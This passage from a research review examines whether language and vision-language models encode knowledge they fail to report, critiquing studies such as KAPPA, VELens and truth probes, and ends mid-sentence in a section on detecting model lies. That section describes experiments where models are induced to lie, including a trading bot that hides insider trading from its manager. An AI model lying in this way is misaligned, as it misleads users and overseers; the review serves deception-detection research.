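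As a simple example, suppose there are two options, A and B, and the activation is (1, 3, 4, 2). The prediction probe reads the first two numbers and the knowledge probe reads the last two. The prediction scores are (1, 3), which favour B, and the knowledge scores are (4, 2), which favour A. KAPPA changes the activation to (4, 2, 4, 2), so both sets of scores now favour A.

In the main experiments, however, Park and colleagues multiplied the knowledge scores by 30 when they edited one layer and by 10 when they edited three or six layers. With a factor of 30, the example would become (120, 60, 4, 2). This pushes the model much more strongly towards the knowledge probe's choice than matching the scores would.

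The table shows the percentage of right answers for Llama 3.1 8B, with the best of the one-, three- and six-layer versions of KAPPA:

| Benchmark | Original model | Best KAPPA version | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | 56.7 | 73.5 | 76.3 |
| BBQ-Age, a test of age bias | 59.9 | 76.8 | 89.1 |
| BBQ-Religion, a test of religious bias | 67.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
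| BBH-Algorithmic, mostly logic puzzles | 45.1 | 50.1 | 50.7 |
| BBH-NLP, language and common sense | 59.6 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | 32.6 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

Choosing the best version after seeing the results overstates the method's benefit. On BBQ-Religion, for instance, the six-layer version reached only 68.8%. Qwen 2.5 7B also improved less on TruthfulQA, from 58.8% to 64.1% at best, although its knowledge probe scored 80.1%. Still, KAPPA raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all five models tested.

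There was almost no gap on most benchmarks of factual knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the knowledge probe scored 0.2 points higher than Llama's answers and the same as Qwen's. On PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research, it scored the same as Llama's answers and slightly lower than Qwen's. The humanities questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, were an exception, with gains of about three points. Most of the large gaps therefore came from questions that tend to elicit false or biased answers.

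The subspaces transferred poorly between benchmarks, though transfer between related tasks brought some gains. For example, the subspaces from TruthfulQA increased agreement between Llama's answers and the knowledge probe on BBQ-Age by 5.72 points. Park and colleagues also removed the answer options and applied KAPPA as Qwen wrote its answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, barely changed on BBQ-Age, and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

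The GSM8K results also show that a probe may recover much less than asking the question differently. When Qwen had to choose among options immediately, it scored 47.8% and the knowledge probe scored 50.3%. When Qwen gave free-form answers, without KAPPA, it scored 91.6%, presumably because it had room to work through the problem.

Editing the prediction scores with KAPPA changes the answer, which suggests that the model uses something in the prediction subspace. But KAPPA itself reads the knowledge scores and copies them into that subspace, so a changed answer doesn't show that the model would ordinarily use the knowledge subspace, or that the original error came from a failed connection between the two subspaces. Testing that would require changing the knowledge directions alone.

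### Missing facts and facts that the model fails to recall

A wrong answer could mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but didn't recall it for that question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases without reading activations, so they could include closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Their benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. They tested 13 models and collected eight responses per question, both with and without "thinking" (intermediate reasoning before the answer).

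Two of the ten questions test whether the model has stored the fact. The researchers give the model the original Wikipedia passage up to where the answer appears, then ask it to complete the sentence or answer a direct question. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are right. This defines "encoded" by the model's behaviour and doesn't locate the fact in any activation.

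The test for knowing a fact is stricter. The model must usually answer all four ordinary questions about the fact correctly, with two wordings in each direction. If the passage says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, two questions ask where Oasis played their first gig and two ask which band played its first gig there.

By these tests, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without thinking. With thinking, the share they failed to recall fell to 11–12%. In models optimised for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall, compared with 5–20% of the facts they did not encode. Since each question needs only one fact, Calderon and colleagues think the main benefit is better recall rather than deduction from other facts.

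They also found that a fact's rarity affects recall more than encoding. For facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages in the sample, Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% and directly recalled 84.6% of those it encoded. For the least-visited fifth, it encoded 94.5% and directly recalled 63.3% of those.

The scoring rules account for some of this difference. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one question out of two, but as known only if it succeeds on four out of four. If each question had an independent 80% chance of success, a fact would count as encoded 96% of the time and as known 41% of the time. At a 95% chance, those figures would rise to almost 100% and 81%. A modest drop in reliability could therefore produce a small gap in encoding and a large one in recall. Answers about the same fact are not independent, so the true effect should be weaker, but the contrast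 alone doesn't prove that recall is a separate bottleneck.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that what other studies call hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context. This may apply to the 9% of questions in *Inside-Out* where the true answer never appeared in 1,000 samples. All the samples for a question came from the same prompt, and the models had to give only the answer. Giving the models a passage about the subject, or letting them reason first, might have produced answers that more samples from that prompt would not.

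### Other reasons a probe can do better

A probe learns from labelled examples that the model usually isn't given. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with true answers to test how much such examples could improve its answers. The fine-tuned model's answers beat a probe on the original model by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets, and did 1.7 points worse on a third. An advantage over the model's own answers can therefore come from the probe's training.

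Gekhman and colleagues rule out the possibility that the probe learned the tested facts from its labels. They used different people, companies and works in the training and test questions. They also trained classifiers on the text alone and on the model's input embeddings. These scored about 50% on balanced test pairs, which is chance, while the probe scored 64.0%. The probe could still have learned how to judge answers in general, which the output methods were not trained to do. Giving those methods the same labelled examples would make the comparison fairer.

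Park and colleagues' design is more exposed to this problem because they usually trained and tested their probes on the same benchmark. In BBQ, the right option is often "undetermined". The model chose it in only 13–27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38–51%. The probes may have learned from the labels that this kind of option is often right, which would improve their accuracy without revealing any hidden fact. Their poor transfer between benchmarks fits this explanation, although it could also mean that the model encodes different kinds of answers in different ways. Calderon and colleagues avoid the problem because they trained no probe.

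A probe may also be better calibrated than the model's output, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right. Liu and colleagues compared probes with the outputs of GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions and found the probes substantially better calibrated. In many disagreements, the output was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. In others, the probe and the output did well on different questions, and combining them improved on the probe alone in four of six cases.

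Only one dataset had many cases in which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and the probes also made many errors on that dataset. Liu and colleagues call these cases "deception" to match earlier work, but they don't claim the model intended to mislead.

Simple miscalibration does not affect K. Halving or squaring all the output probabilities would leave the candidates in the same order, so a probe can't raise K just by having more realistic confidence. The ROC-AUC used by Orgad and colleagues is less protected because it compares answers to different questions, and a probe can score higher by detecting which questions are hard for the model. Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats and kept the one that spread the model's choices most evenly across the options. This reduces a bias towards option A, but not a tendency to avoid "undetermined" wherever it appears.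 Calderon and colleagues score the answers that models give, so better-calibrated probes can't produce their gap.

Finally, recognising an answer may be easier than producing it. This could explain much of the 9% result, where the model had to generate the true answer but the probe only had to rank it. It can't explain the 40% average gap in *Inside-Out*, because P(True) also judges answers that the researchers supply, and the probe still outperformed it. It also can't explain Park and colleagues' gaps, because in multiple-choice questions both the model and the probe are given the options.

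Calderon and colleagues found direct evidence that recognition differs from recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. But when the researchers offered multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. This comparison applies the same scoring rule to both directions, so it avoids the imbalance between the tests for encoding and knowing. It also shows that a model's ordinary answers can reveal a fact it failed to produce, if the question takes a suitable form.

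## Details a vision-language model encodes but does not report

A language model may get a fact wrong because it never learned it, but when a vision-language model is asked about a picture, the image contains the answer. If the model calls a red traffic light green, either its vision encoder failed to encode the colour, or the colour was lost or outweighed between the encoder and the output head. Calderon and colleagues made a similar distinction for text, between facts a model lacks and facts it fails to recall.

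### The encoder alone and the whole model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared four vision-language models with their vision encoders alone on six visual tasks. Each model joined a different vision encoder to the same language model, Vicuna v1.5. Training had changed only the connector between the two, so the encoder inside each model was identical to the one tested alone.

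Three of the tasks involve matching points. One picture has a single dot, a second has four dots labelled A to D, and the model must name the letter of the corresponding point. To read the encoder directly, the researchers took the activation of the patch under each dot and chose the letter whose patch had the highest cosine similarity to the reference. This needs no training. In the depth task, which asks which of two boxed objects is nearer to the camera, they trained a small network on other photographs to estimate depth from the encoder's activations. They also ran the full models with a blank image, to see what the text alone would produce. These are averages over the four encoders:

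| Task | Read from the encoder | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same part on two objects | 43.5% | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| Match the same point in two photographs of a scene | 67.6% | 22.1% | 24.5% |
| Match parts with the same function | 33.4% | 16.3% | 15.8% |
| Pick the nearer object | 86.2% | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Pick the painting in the same style | 73.1% | 50.6% | 43.8% |
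| Find the odd one out among 3D objects | 54.3% | 31.9% | 31.0% |

Most of the full models' scores were close to chance, which is 25% on the matching tasks and 50% on depth and style, and giving the models the picture barely improved their scores. The ranking of the encoders also changed. DINOv2 gave the most accurate readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it came first on none. Fu and colleagues found similar drops in three widely used models, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder along with the rest of the model.

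To find where the information went, the researchers repeated the readout after the bridge and at each layer of the language model. The readout generally worked about as well at these points as at the encoder. They then fine-tuned one part of the model at a time on 5,000 examples of a task, adjusting the same number of parameters in each case. On most tasks, tuning the language model helped more than tuning the encoder or the bridge, and afterwards its early layers attended more to the dots and their letters. Adding as many as ten trainable vectors to the prompt made little difference.

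This is good evidence that the encoder's information survives into the language model. But the readout's task is easier than the model's. The researchers specify which patches to compare and how to compare them, whereas the model has to find the dots, match them to the letters and work out from the question that it should compare them. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the model lacked a procedure that fine-tuning then supplied. The language model also isn't always the bottleneck. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues argue from experiments on three models with CLIP encoders that a strong language model can make up for weak visual features.

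### Ranking "red" against its rivals

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, studied errors on a more ordinary task than matching dots. They showed two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 6,074 photographs of crowded scenes and asked for the colour, material or shape of a named object, listing the possible answers in the prompt. Their method, VELens, tests whether the visual tokens encode both the object and its correct attribute.

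For the attribute, it works as follows:

1. Take the visual tokens that fall inside the object's outline, which the dataset's annotations provide.
2. Apply the logit lens to each of them at every layer, to rank all the words in the vocabulary.
3. For each token, compute s = (rival words ranked below the right answer) / (all rival words). The rivals of "red" are the other colours on the list. Each word counts in several spellings, with and without a capital or a leading space, and the right answer takes the rank of its best-placed spelling.
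4. Average s over the tokens, which gives one score per layer.
5. Feed the list of layer scores to a logistic regression, trained on attributes that annotators marked as present or absent. A probability of at least 0.5 counts as detection.

Suppose that at some layer, "yellow" ranks 25th in the vocabulary for a patch of a traffic light, "red" 40th, "green" 90th, "blue" 700th and "white" 1,200th. Three of the four other colours rank below red, so s is 0.75. A lens that listed only the top few words for this patch would have missed the colour.

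The object probe uses the same score but compares "traffic light" with all the other words in the vocabulary, and its regression learns to distinguish tokens inside the outline from tokens outside it. Veikherman and colleagues also tried a version that measures how strongly the object's name in the question attends to the patches inside the outline. This worked better, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for the first version. Combining it with the ranked attribute scores gave the best joint results, 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. The combination tests more than what the visual tokens encode, because attention from the question is part of how the model retrieves information from the picture.

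Ordinary linear probes did almost as well as VELens. On LLaVA, they scored 0.93 for colour, against 0.97 for VELens, and on Qwen both methods scored 0.94 for material. VELens has a clearer advantage when labelled examples are scarce. It also works on colours missing from its training data, which probes trained separately for each colour can't do.

The visual tokens come before the question in both models, so their activations can't depend on what the user asks. VELens can therefore show that a model encoded red at some place in the picture, but not that it classified the light as red.

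### A lower bound on encoded evidence

VELens detected both the object and the right attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probes can produce false negatives and false positives, Veikherman and colleagues derive bounds on the true share.

Let μ be the share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence. The probe's misses include some of these errors, where it overlooked the evidence, and some of the rest, where there was nothing to find. Leaving out the first group can only make the total smaller, so

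miss rate ≥ (1 − μ) × (miss rate when the evidence is absent).

Nobody can measure the last quantity, because nobody knows in which errors the evidence is absent. As a substitute, the researchers add random noise to the pixels of the object and measure how often the probe misses the evidence in the noisy picture. If the substitute is no larger than the quantity it replaces, then

μ ≥ 1 − (miss rate on the original pictures) / (miss rate on the noisy pictures).

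For LLaVA, detection in 84.4% of errors means a miss rate of 15.6%. The published lower bound is 77.5%, which implies a miss rate of about 69.3% on the noisy pictures:

1 − 0.156 / 0.693 = 0.775.

For Qwen, a miss rate of 30.0% and a lower bound of 61.0% imply that the probe missed the evidence in about 77% of the noisy pictures.

The upper bound uses pictures in which the researchers blurred everything except the object:

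μ ≤ (detection rate on the original pictures) / (detection rate on the blurred pictures).

The blurring raised detection for LLaVA only to 88.8%, so the upper bound is about 95%, which excludes very little. The paper also gives a detection rate of 86.5% for the unaltered pictures, without explaining the difference from 84.4%, and that figure would raise the bound to 97%.

Both bounds assume probe dominance. For the lower bound, this means the probe must fail to detect the evidence at least as often when the original activations lack it as when the researchers add noise. This could easily be false, because noise damages everything about an object, including features that merely tend to accompany its colour. In a clear photograph, the visual tokens might encode "fire engine" but not the colour, and the lens might still rank "red" highly because the two words often occur together. If the probe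 failed to detect the evidence in only 40% of the cases where it was really absent, the lower bound for LLaVA would fall to 1 − 0.156/0.4, or 61%. If it failed in only 25% of them, the bound would fall to 38%.

The noise experiments show that the probe is sensitive to the object's appearance, but not that it is specific to the attribute in question. As the researchers increased the noise from none to 90%, detection in LLaVA's original errors fell from 86.5% to 10.4%, while the model's overall error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%. For the bound, they used 30% noise, which left the objects recognisable.

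Another problem is that the researchers simplified the labels by reducing 20 descriptions of shape to five, and "octagonal" became "triangular". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore marked wrong, but a probe trained on these labels could learn to accept "triangular" for octagons. This would count as a case of the model encoding the shape without reporting it, even though the model's answer had only failed to match the labeling convention.

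The correct material can also be detected without ranking above the model's answer. With 15 materials on the list, it could rank second or third and still get a high score. The title *Encoded but Unused* is therefore stronger than the result supports. A model might have used the evidence for "wood" but answered "metal" because the evidence for "metal" was stronger. In the body of the paper, Veikherman and colleagues more carefully describe the evidence in these errors as unsuccessfully used.

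### More attention to the object

If the evidence is encoded but has too little effect on the answer, strengthening the connection between them should help. The researchers added 2 to the attention scores from each word of the question to the object's visual tokens, before the softmax and at every layer. This multiplies the weight of those tokens by about 7.4 relative to all others. The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had detected the evidence and 12% of those in which it had not.

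This difference is the best support for VELens, since it comes from an intervention and doesn't depend on probe dominance. However, roughly three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained, and the intervention turned 4.74% of right answers into wrong ones. At these rates, on 1,000 questions with LLaVA's error rate of 39.2%, the intervention would correct about 91 answers and spoil about 29. The 12% could mean that VELens missed some of the evidence, or that any disturbance this large will correct some wrong answers. Increasing attention to an unrelated part of the image by the same amount would help distinguish these explanations.

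The researchers also had to know where the object was, so they present the intervention as a proof of concept. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, avoid this requirement. They use attention in the model's deeper layers to locate the relevant regions, then mask the image to highlight them. They report consistent accuracy gains without further training for models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

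### When the usual answer wins

VELens can't show why the evidence fails to determine the answer. One possible reason is that the language model has a strong prior for a different answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* with 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and 727 pictures that reverse the usual sizes of two objects. They applied the logit lens at the last position in ten open models and compared the score of the answer shown in the picture, such as "blue", with that of the usual answer, "yellow".

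On the colour pictures, "blue" did not rank consistently above "yellow" until 36% to 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. At the last layer, "blue" ranked higher in 58% of cases for the smaller version of InternVL2 and 96% for LLaVA-OneVision. The results on size are less reliable, because changing "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?" reduced agreement to about half.

To find out whether the models had encoded the unusual colour when they got it wrong, the researchers compared the activation for a blue banana with the activation for an ordinary yellow one:

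distance = ‖h(blue banana) − h(yellow banana)‖.

The average distance for right answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average for wrong ones, so the activations differed by about the same amount in both cases. The paper concludes that the model encodes "blue" almost equally strongly whether it answers "blue" or "yellow".

A distance alone can't support this conclusion. Suppose an activation had two numbers, the first tracking the colour of the banana and the second the texture of its skin, which the editing had slightly changed. Moves from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and from (0, 3) to (0, 0) both have length 3, but only the first involves colour. The same distance could therefore occur whether the colour is easy to read from the activation or missing from it.

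The linear probes trained by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues are better evidence. A tenth of the way through the layers, the probes identified the visual attribute with a ROC-AUC above 0.86 in every model, and by the middle layers they exceeded 0.99. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between pictures the model got right and pictures it got wrong. However, the researchers acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would test more directly whether the activations encode the attribute or only features correlated with it.

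Across seven models, the gap between the two scores at the last layer predicted how often the model's answer matched the picture (rank correlation 0.847), while the distance between activations did not. But an answer counts as a match when "blue" has the higher score at the last layer. The gap and the match rate are therefore almost the same measurement, so their correlation doesn't explain the errors.

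They also used patching, replacing the activations for the blue banana at every position in one layer with those for the yellow banana. This changed 60% to 84% of the outputs from "blue" to "yellow". Replacing the activation at the last position alone changed at most 1%, and replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2%. The visual tokens therefore carry the colour information that the models use. However, the models had originally answered correctly for these pictures, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model sees a blue banana and answers "yellow", which is the error the paper sets out to explain. No output changed from "yellow" to "blue", as expected when the inserted activations come from a yellow banana.

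Steering modestly improved the accuracy of three models. The researchers added the average difference between activations for unusual and ordinary pictures to each model's activations. At the best of the five layers tested for each model, this raised accuracy on 293 pictures by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points, and a version that used a sparse autoencoder raised it by up to 3.8 points. The objects in these pictures all had unusual colours, so accuracy would also have risen if steering simply made the models less likely to give the usual answer. Testing the steered models on objects with their usual colours, such as yellow bananas, would show whether this happened or whether the models' answers reflected the pictures more accurately.

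### Details without names

In *Hidden in plain sight*, the full models did worst at matching points, a task where there is often no usual answer to mislead them. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models handle visual details by naming them. A model can match the pedals of two bicycles by recognising both as "pedal", but it has no such word for the place where two particular tubes of the frame meet.

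The researchers divided more than 23,000 matching questions according to whether the reference point had a common name. They also made artificial tasks. One used both familiar shapes, such as stars, and randomly generated squiggles. Another used faces of celebrities the model could recognise and faces of people who don't exist. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B. For the last column, the researchers compared activations directly, as Fu and colleagues had done, and reported the accuracy at the layer that worked best.

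| Task | Items | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Read from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on objects | Named | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Points on objects | Unnamed | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Shapes | Familiar | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Shapes | Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Faces | Celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Faces | Unknown | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

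The activations scored 0.1 points higher than the better of the two kinds of answer on familiar shapes and 29.0 points higher on squiggles. For faces, the two margins were much closer together, at 7.6 and 8.4 points. Written reasoning helped more with named points than with unnamed ones, and it clearly hurt performance on squiggles. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this harm to descriptions the model invented and then relied on.

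The pattern held in nearly every model tested. The smallest InternVL3.5 was an exception, with a larger gap for named points than for unnamed ones, but its immediate answers were close to guessing even on the named points. Unnamed details were also harder to read from the activations, so their disadvantage isn't limited to the output.

The strongest evidence for the role of names is that models got better at matching unfamiliar shapes after being trained on arbitrary names for them. Training directly on the matching task generalised even better, although the words decoded by the logit lens then differed less between shapes. Names therefore help a model use visual details, but it can also learn to compare them without names. The answers to VELens's questions were all common words such as "red", "wood" and "round", so missing names can't explain most of the errors on those questions.

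### Blurring the part that matters

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question asks about and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Across six models and three sets of questions, the probabilities hardly changed in 40% to 97% of cases. When Zhang blurred the whole image in a smaller test on Qwen3-VL-8B, that share was only 6%.

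Zhang then took 83 cases in which Qwen3-VL had been insensitive to the blur and trained a linear probe on the vision encoder of each of the six models. The probes distinguished blurred from clear pictures with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answers changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. Zhang subtracted the second figure from the first, found a gap of 66 to 71 percentage points, and concluded that the encoder's signal doesn't reach the output.

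The probes detect blur, though, and nobody asked the models about blur. If the question is whether the picture contains a dog, blurring the picture should not change the answer. A change in the encoder's activations therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored evidence relevant to the question.

The size of the gap is also misleading, because a probe that guessed would be 50% accurate. A model whose answers never changed would therefore have a gap of 0.50 even if its encoder carried no information about the blur. Zhang also selected the 83 cases because Qwen3-VL's output had barely changed, so its low rate of changed answers was inevitable. The selection matters less for the other five models, but the models' outputs tended to be insensitive to blur in the same pictures, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. In a comparison group of sensitive cases, the probes were 86% to 91% accurate,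 so the blur was probably easier to detect there.

Insensitivity to blur didn't consistently predict errors. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if objects are present, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of its least sensitive cases wrong and none of its most sensitive ones. On MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, it got 15% of the least sensitive cases wrong and 25% of the most sensitive. The study is a useful warning that correct answers may depend little on the picture, but it can't show that the model encoded a particular detail and then lost it.

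### Vision and language vectors that don't match

The problem might also start where the vision model connects to the language model. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that no linear map (multiplication by one fixed matrix) can translate between vision models' and language models' representations of concepts. They attribute the mismatch to a difference in what pictures and texts contain, so they don't expect larger models to remove it.

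Their main theorem concerns combinations of concepts that cancel out. If the vector for "zebra" equals the vector for "horse" plus the vector for "stripes", then zebra − horse − stripes = 0. Write v₁, v₂ and so on for the concepts' vectors in one space and w₁, w₂ and so on for their vectors in another. A matrix that turns every v into the corresponding w exists if and only if

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … = 0 always implies a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … = 0.

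Analogies are combinations of this kind, because "king is to queen as man is to woman" means that king − queen − man + woman is approximately 0. The researchers collected pictures for 746 concepts that appear in 15,455 analogies. The right completion was among the top ten candidates more than 75% of the time for text encoders and less than 45% of the time for vision encoders.

But the theorem applies in only one direction, which weakens the conclusion. An analogy that holds in language but not in vision rules out a linear map from language to vision. A bridge has to map vision to language, and it can discard differences that only the vision encoder represents. In the paper's own example, one space represents four concepts as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other represents them as (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). No matrix can turn the single numbers into the pairs, since 4 is four times 1 but (4,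 2) isn't four times (1, 1). The reverse map only has to drop the second number in each pair.

Gideoni and colleagues also compared how similar two images are with how similar their captions are. The mismatch was about three times as large as between two text encoders. For example, two images of city streets had a cosine similarity of 0.96, while their captions had a similarity of 0.44. This rules out a map that preserves all the distances between concepts, but a bridge can work without preserving them.

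Most of these measurements come from separate vision and text encoders, so they don't show that a vision-language model loses any particular detail. A more directly relevant finding is that a combined model can fail to recognise a concept both its parts had learned if the data used to join them didn't include it. Models with better-aligned parts also had fewer failures of other kinds, although this is a correlation. Fu and colleagues could still match patches after the bridge, and LatentLens found that many visual tokens resemble words in the middle layers of a language model. A mismatch might therefore make visual information harder to use without removing it.

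### Which errors and which models

These explanations mostly concern different errors. The expectation that bananas are yellow can explain why a model calls a blue one yellow, but not why it fails to match two squiggles. Models can also have expectations about the form of an answer, though. With a blank image, the models in *Hidden in plain sight* chose among the letters A to D in much the same proportions as with the real pictures. A traffic light has no single usual colour, so an expectation that led a model to call a red one green would have to come from something else in the scene, such as moving cars.

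Of the explanations, the pull of usual answers and the lack of names have the most direct support, because the researchers varied the supposed cause and accuracy changed with it. The studies also used different models, all of them open:

| Study | Vision-language models |
|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Four encoders joined to Vicuna v1.5; Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V, InternVL |
| Veikherman and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
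| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Ten models from the LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, InternVL2, BLIP-2 and DeepSeek-Janus families, up to 72 billion parameters |
| Shahgir and colleagues | Qwen3-VL (2 to 8 billion), InternVL3.5 (2 to 14 billion), Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion) |
| Zhang | LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Idefics3, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B |

VELens's figures of 84.4% and 70.0% therefore come from two seven-billion-parameter models answering three kinds of question, and may not hold for the strongest current systems. Larger models often did better. "Blue" won at the last layer in 75% of cases for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and in 96% for the 72-billion version. Qwen3-VL's score for immediate answers about squiggles rose from 29.0% with two billion parameters to 57.1% with eight billion. But the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL was no more sensitive to blur than the seven-billion version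 on Zhang's measure.

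## Experiments in which models state falsehoods

A model that calls a red light green has usually made a mistake. So to study lying, researchers give a language model a reason to say something false, such as an instruction, a role, a reward or a secret goal. They then train probes to distinguish its falsehoods from its honest answers. The results depend heavily on which falsehoods the researchers count as lies.

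### Error, role, lie and strategy

Suppose a model writes "The Sun travels around the Earth." If it writes this no matter who asks or how they word the question, it has probably made an error. If its system prompt (the operator's instructions, placed before the user's first message) tells it to speak as a Ptolemaic astronomer, the sentence is a role-played falsehood. If the model believes that the Earth travels around the Sun and tells the user the opposite, it is lying. If it lies to give the user a false belief that serves some goal, such as making the user fail an exam, it is engaging in strategic deception.

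Strategic deception is the hardest of these to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs to influence an opponent's beliefs. A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to change what Alice seems to know or suspect and see whether the model adapts its answers.

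Many probe studies therefore look for lies and leave intention aside. *Telling FIBS* aims to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. It accepts three kinds of evidence of belief. The first is clear evidence in the conversation, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model then tells the user it passed. The second is a change of answer, in which the model says one thing under pressure and the opposite when researchers remove the pressure and alter as little else as possible. The third is evidence from the model's training. The paper calls falsehoods identified by the first kind of evidence contextual falsehoods, because a careful reader could spot them from the text. It calls those identified by the other two kinds introspective falsehoods, because recognising them requires knowledge about the model itself.

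By contrast, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The Ptolemaic astronomer's sentence is therefore a lie, even though it fits the role. They use this definition because users see the same false content whatever produced it. A probe that tracked the astronomer's beliefs would fail their test, although it might be a good guide to the role the model was playing.

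### From true statements to lies

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell showed that classifiers trained on a model's activations could predict whether a statement was true. They called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, but a model can process a false statement, or produce one by mistake, without lying.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied something closer to lying. As von Klinski and colleagues describe the method, the same true scientific facts followed either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest. A linear probe learned to use the activations at each token of the fact, except the last five, to tell the two conditions apart. In a second version, the training examples were short scenes in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

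The probes reached a ROC-AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. In one test, a model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip and may trade on it against company policy. If it does, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Lying in reply is more realistic than making a false statement about geography. However, the probe trained on instructions was trained only with true facts. It could have learned to detect an instruction to be dishonest, which might not resemble a lie that a model tells without being instructed to.

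### Truth and the prescribed answer

When a model is instructed to lie, its activations might still encode the truth in the usual form while later layers produce the opposite answer, or the encoding itself might change. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model judged statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" after a system prompt that asked for honesty, asked for dishonesty or mentioned neither.

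Llama judged 97.1% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest prompt and 10.3% under the dishonest one. But Mistral-7B, which the researchers tested only on its answers, still judged 92.2% correctly when told to be dishonest.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the average strength of each feature under honest, neutral and dishonest prompts. The honest and neutral averages were similar throughout the network, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but the honest and dishonest averages diverged sharply between about layers 10 and 16 in Llama. A few features were active almost exclusively under either the honest or the dishonest prompt.

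This shows that the instruction changed the activations, but not that it reversed a truth signal. Each average combines true and false statements. If half are true, a feature that responds to true statements under one prompt and to false ones under the other has the same average under both. The shift in the averages must therefore include something else, perhaps the instruction to be dishonest, which applies to every statement.

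Long and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". The probes worked under all three prompts, so the researchers infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers change which word scores highest. But they trained a new probe for each prompt. When a model always obeys the instruction to lie, its answer is the truth reversed, so negating a probe's weights and its constant b turns a detector of one into a detector of the other. The probes would therefore succeed whether the activations encoded the truth, the planned answer or both. The researchers acknowledge that they ran no causal tests.

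Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains how this ambiguity can make the truth appear to vanish. The paper addresses other reports of truth probes that fail on deceptive models, but its argument also applies here. It uses a game in which the system prompt tells the model whether an access flag is 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

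| | The flag is 1 | The flag is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **An ally asks** | Truth: 1. Prescribed answer: 1 | Truth: 0. Prescribed answer: 0 |
| **A rival asks** | Truth: 1. Prescribed answer: 0 | Truth: 0. Prescribed answer: 1 |

If researchers train a probe only on allies, the labels are the same whether they call them "truth" or "prescribed answer". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two labels are always opposite, so for any such probe

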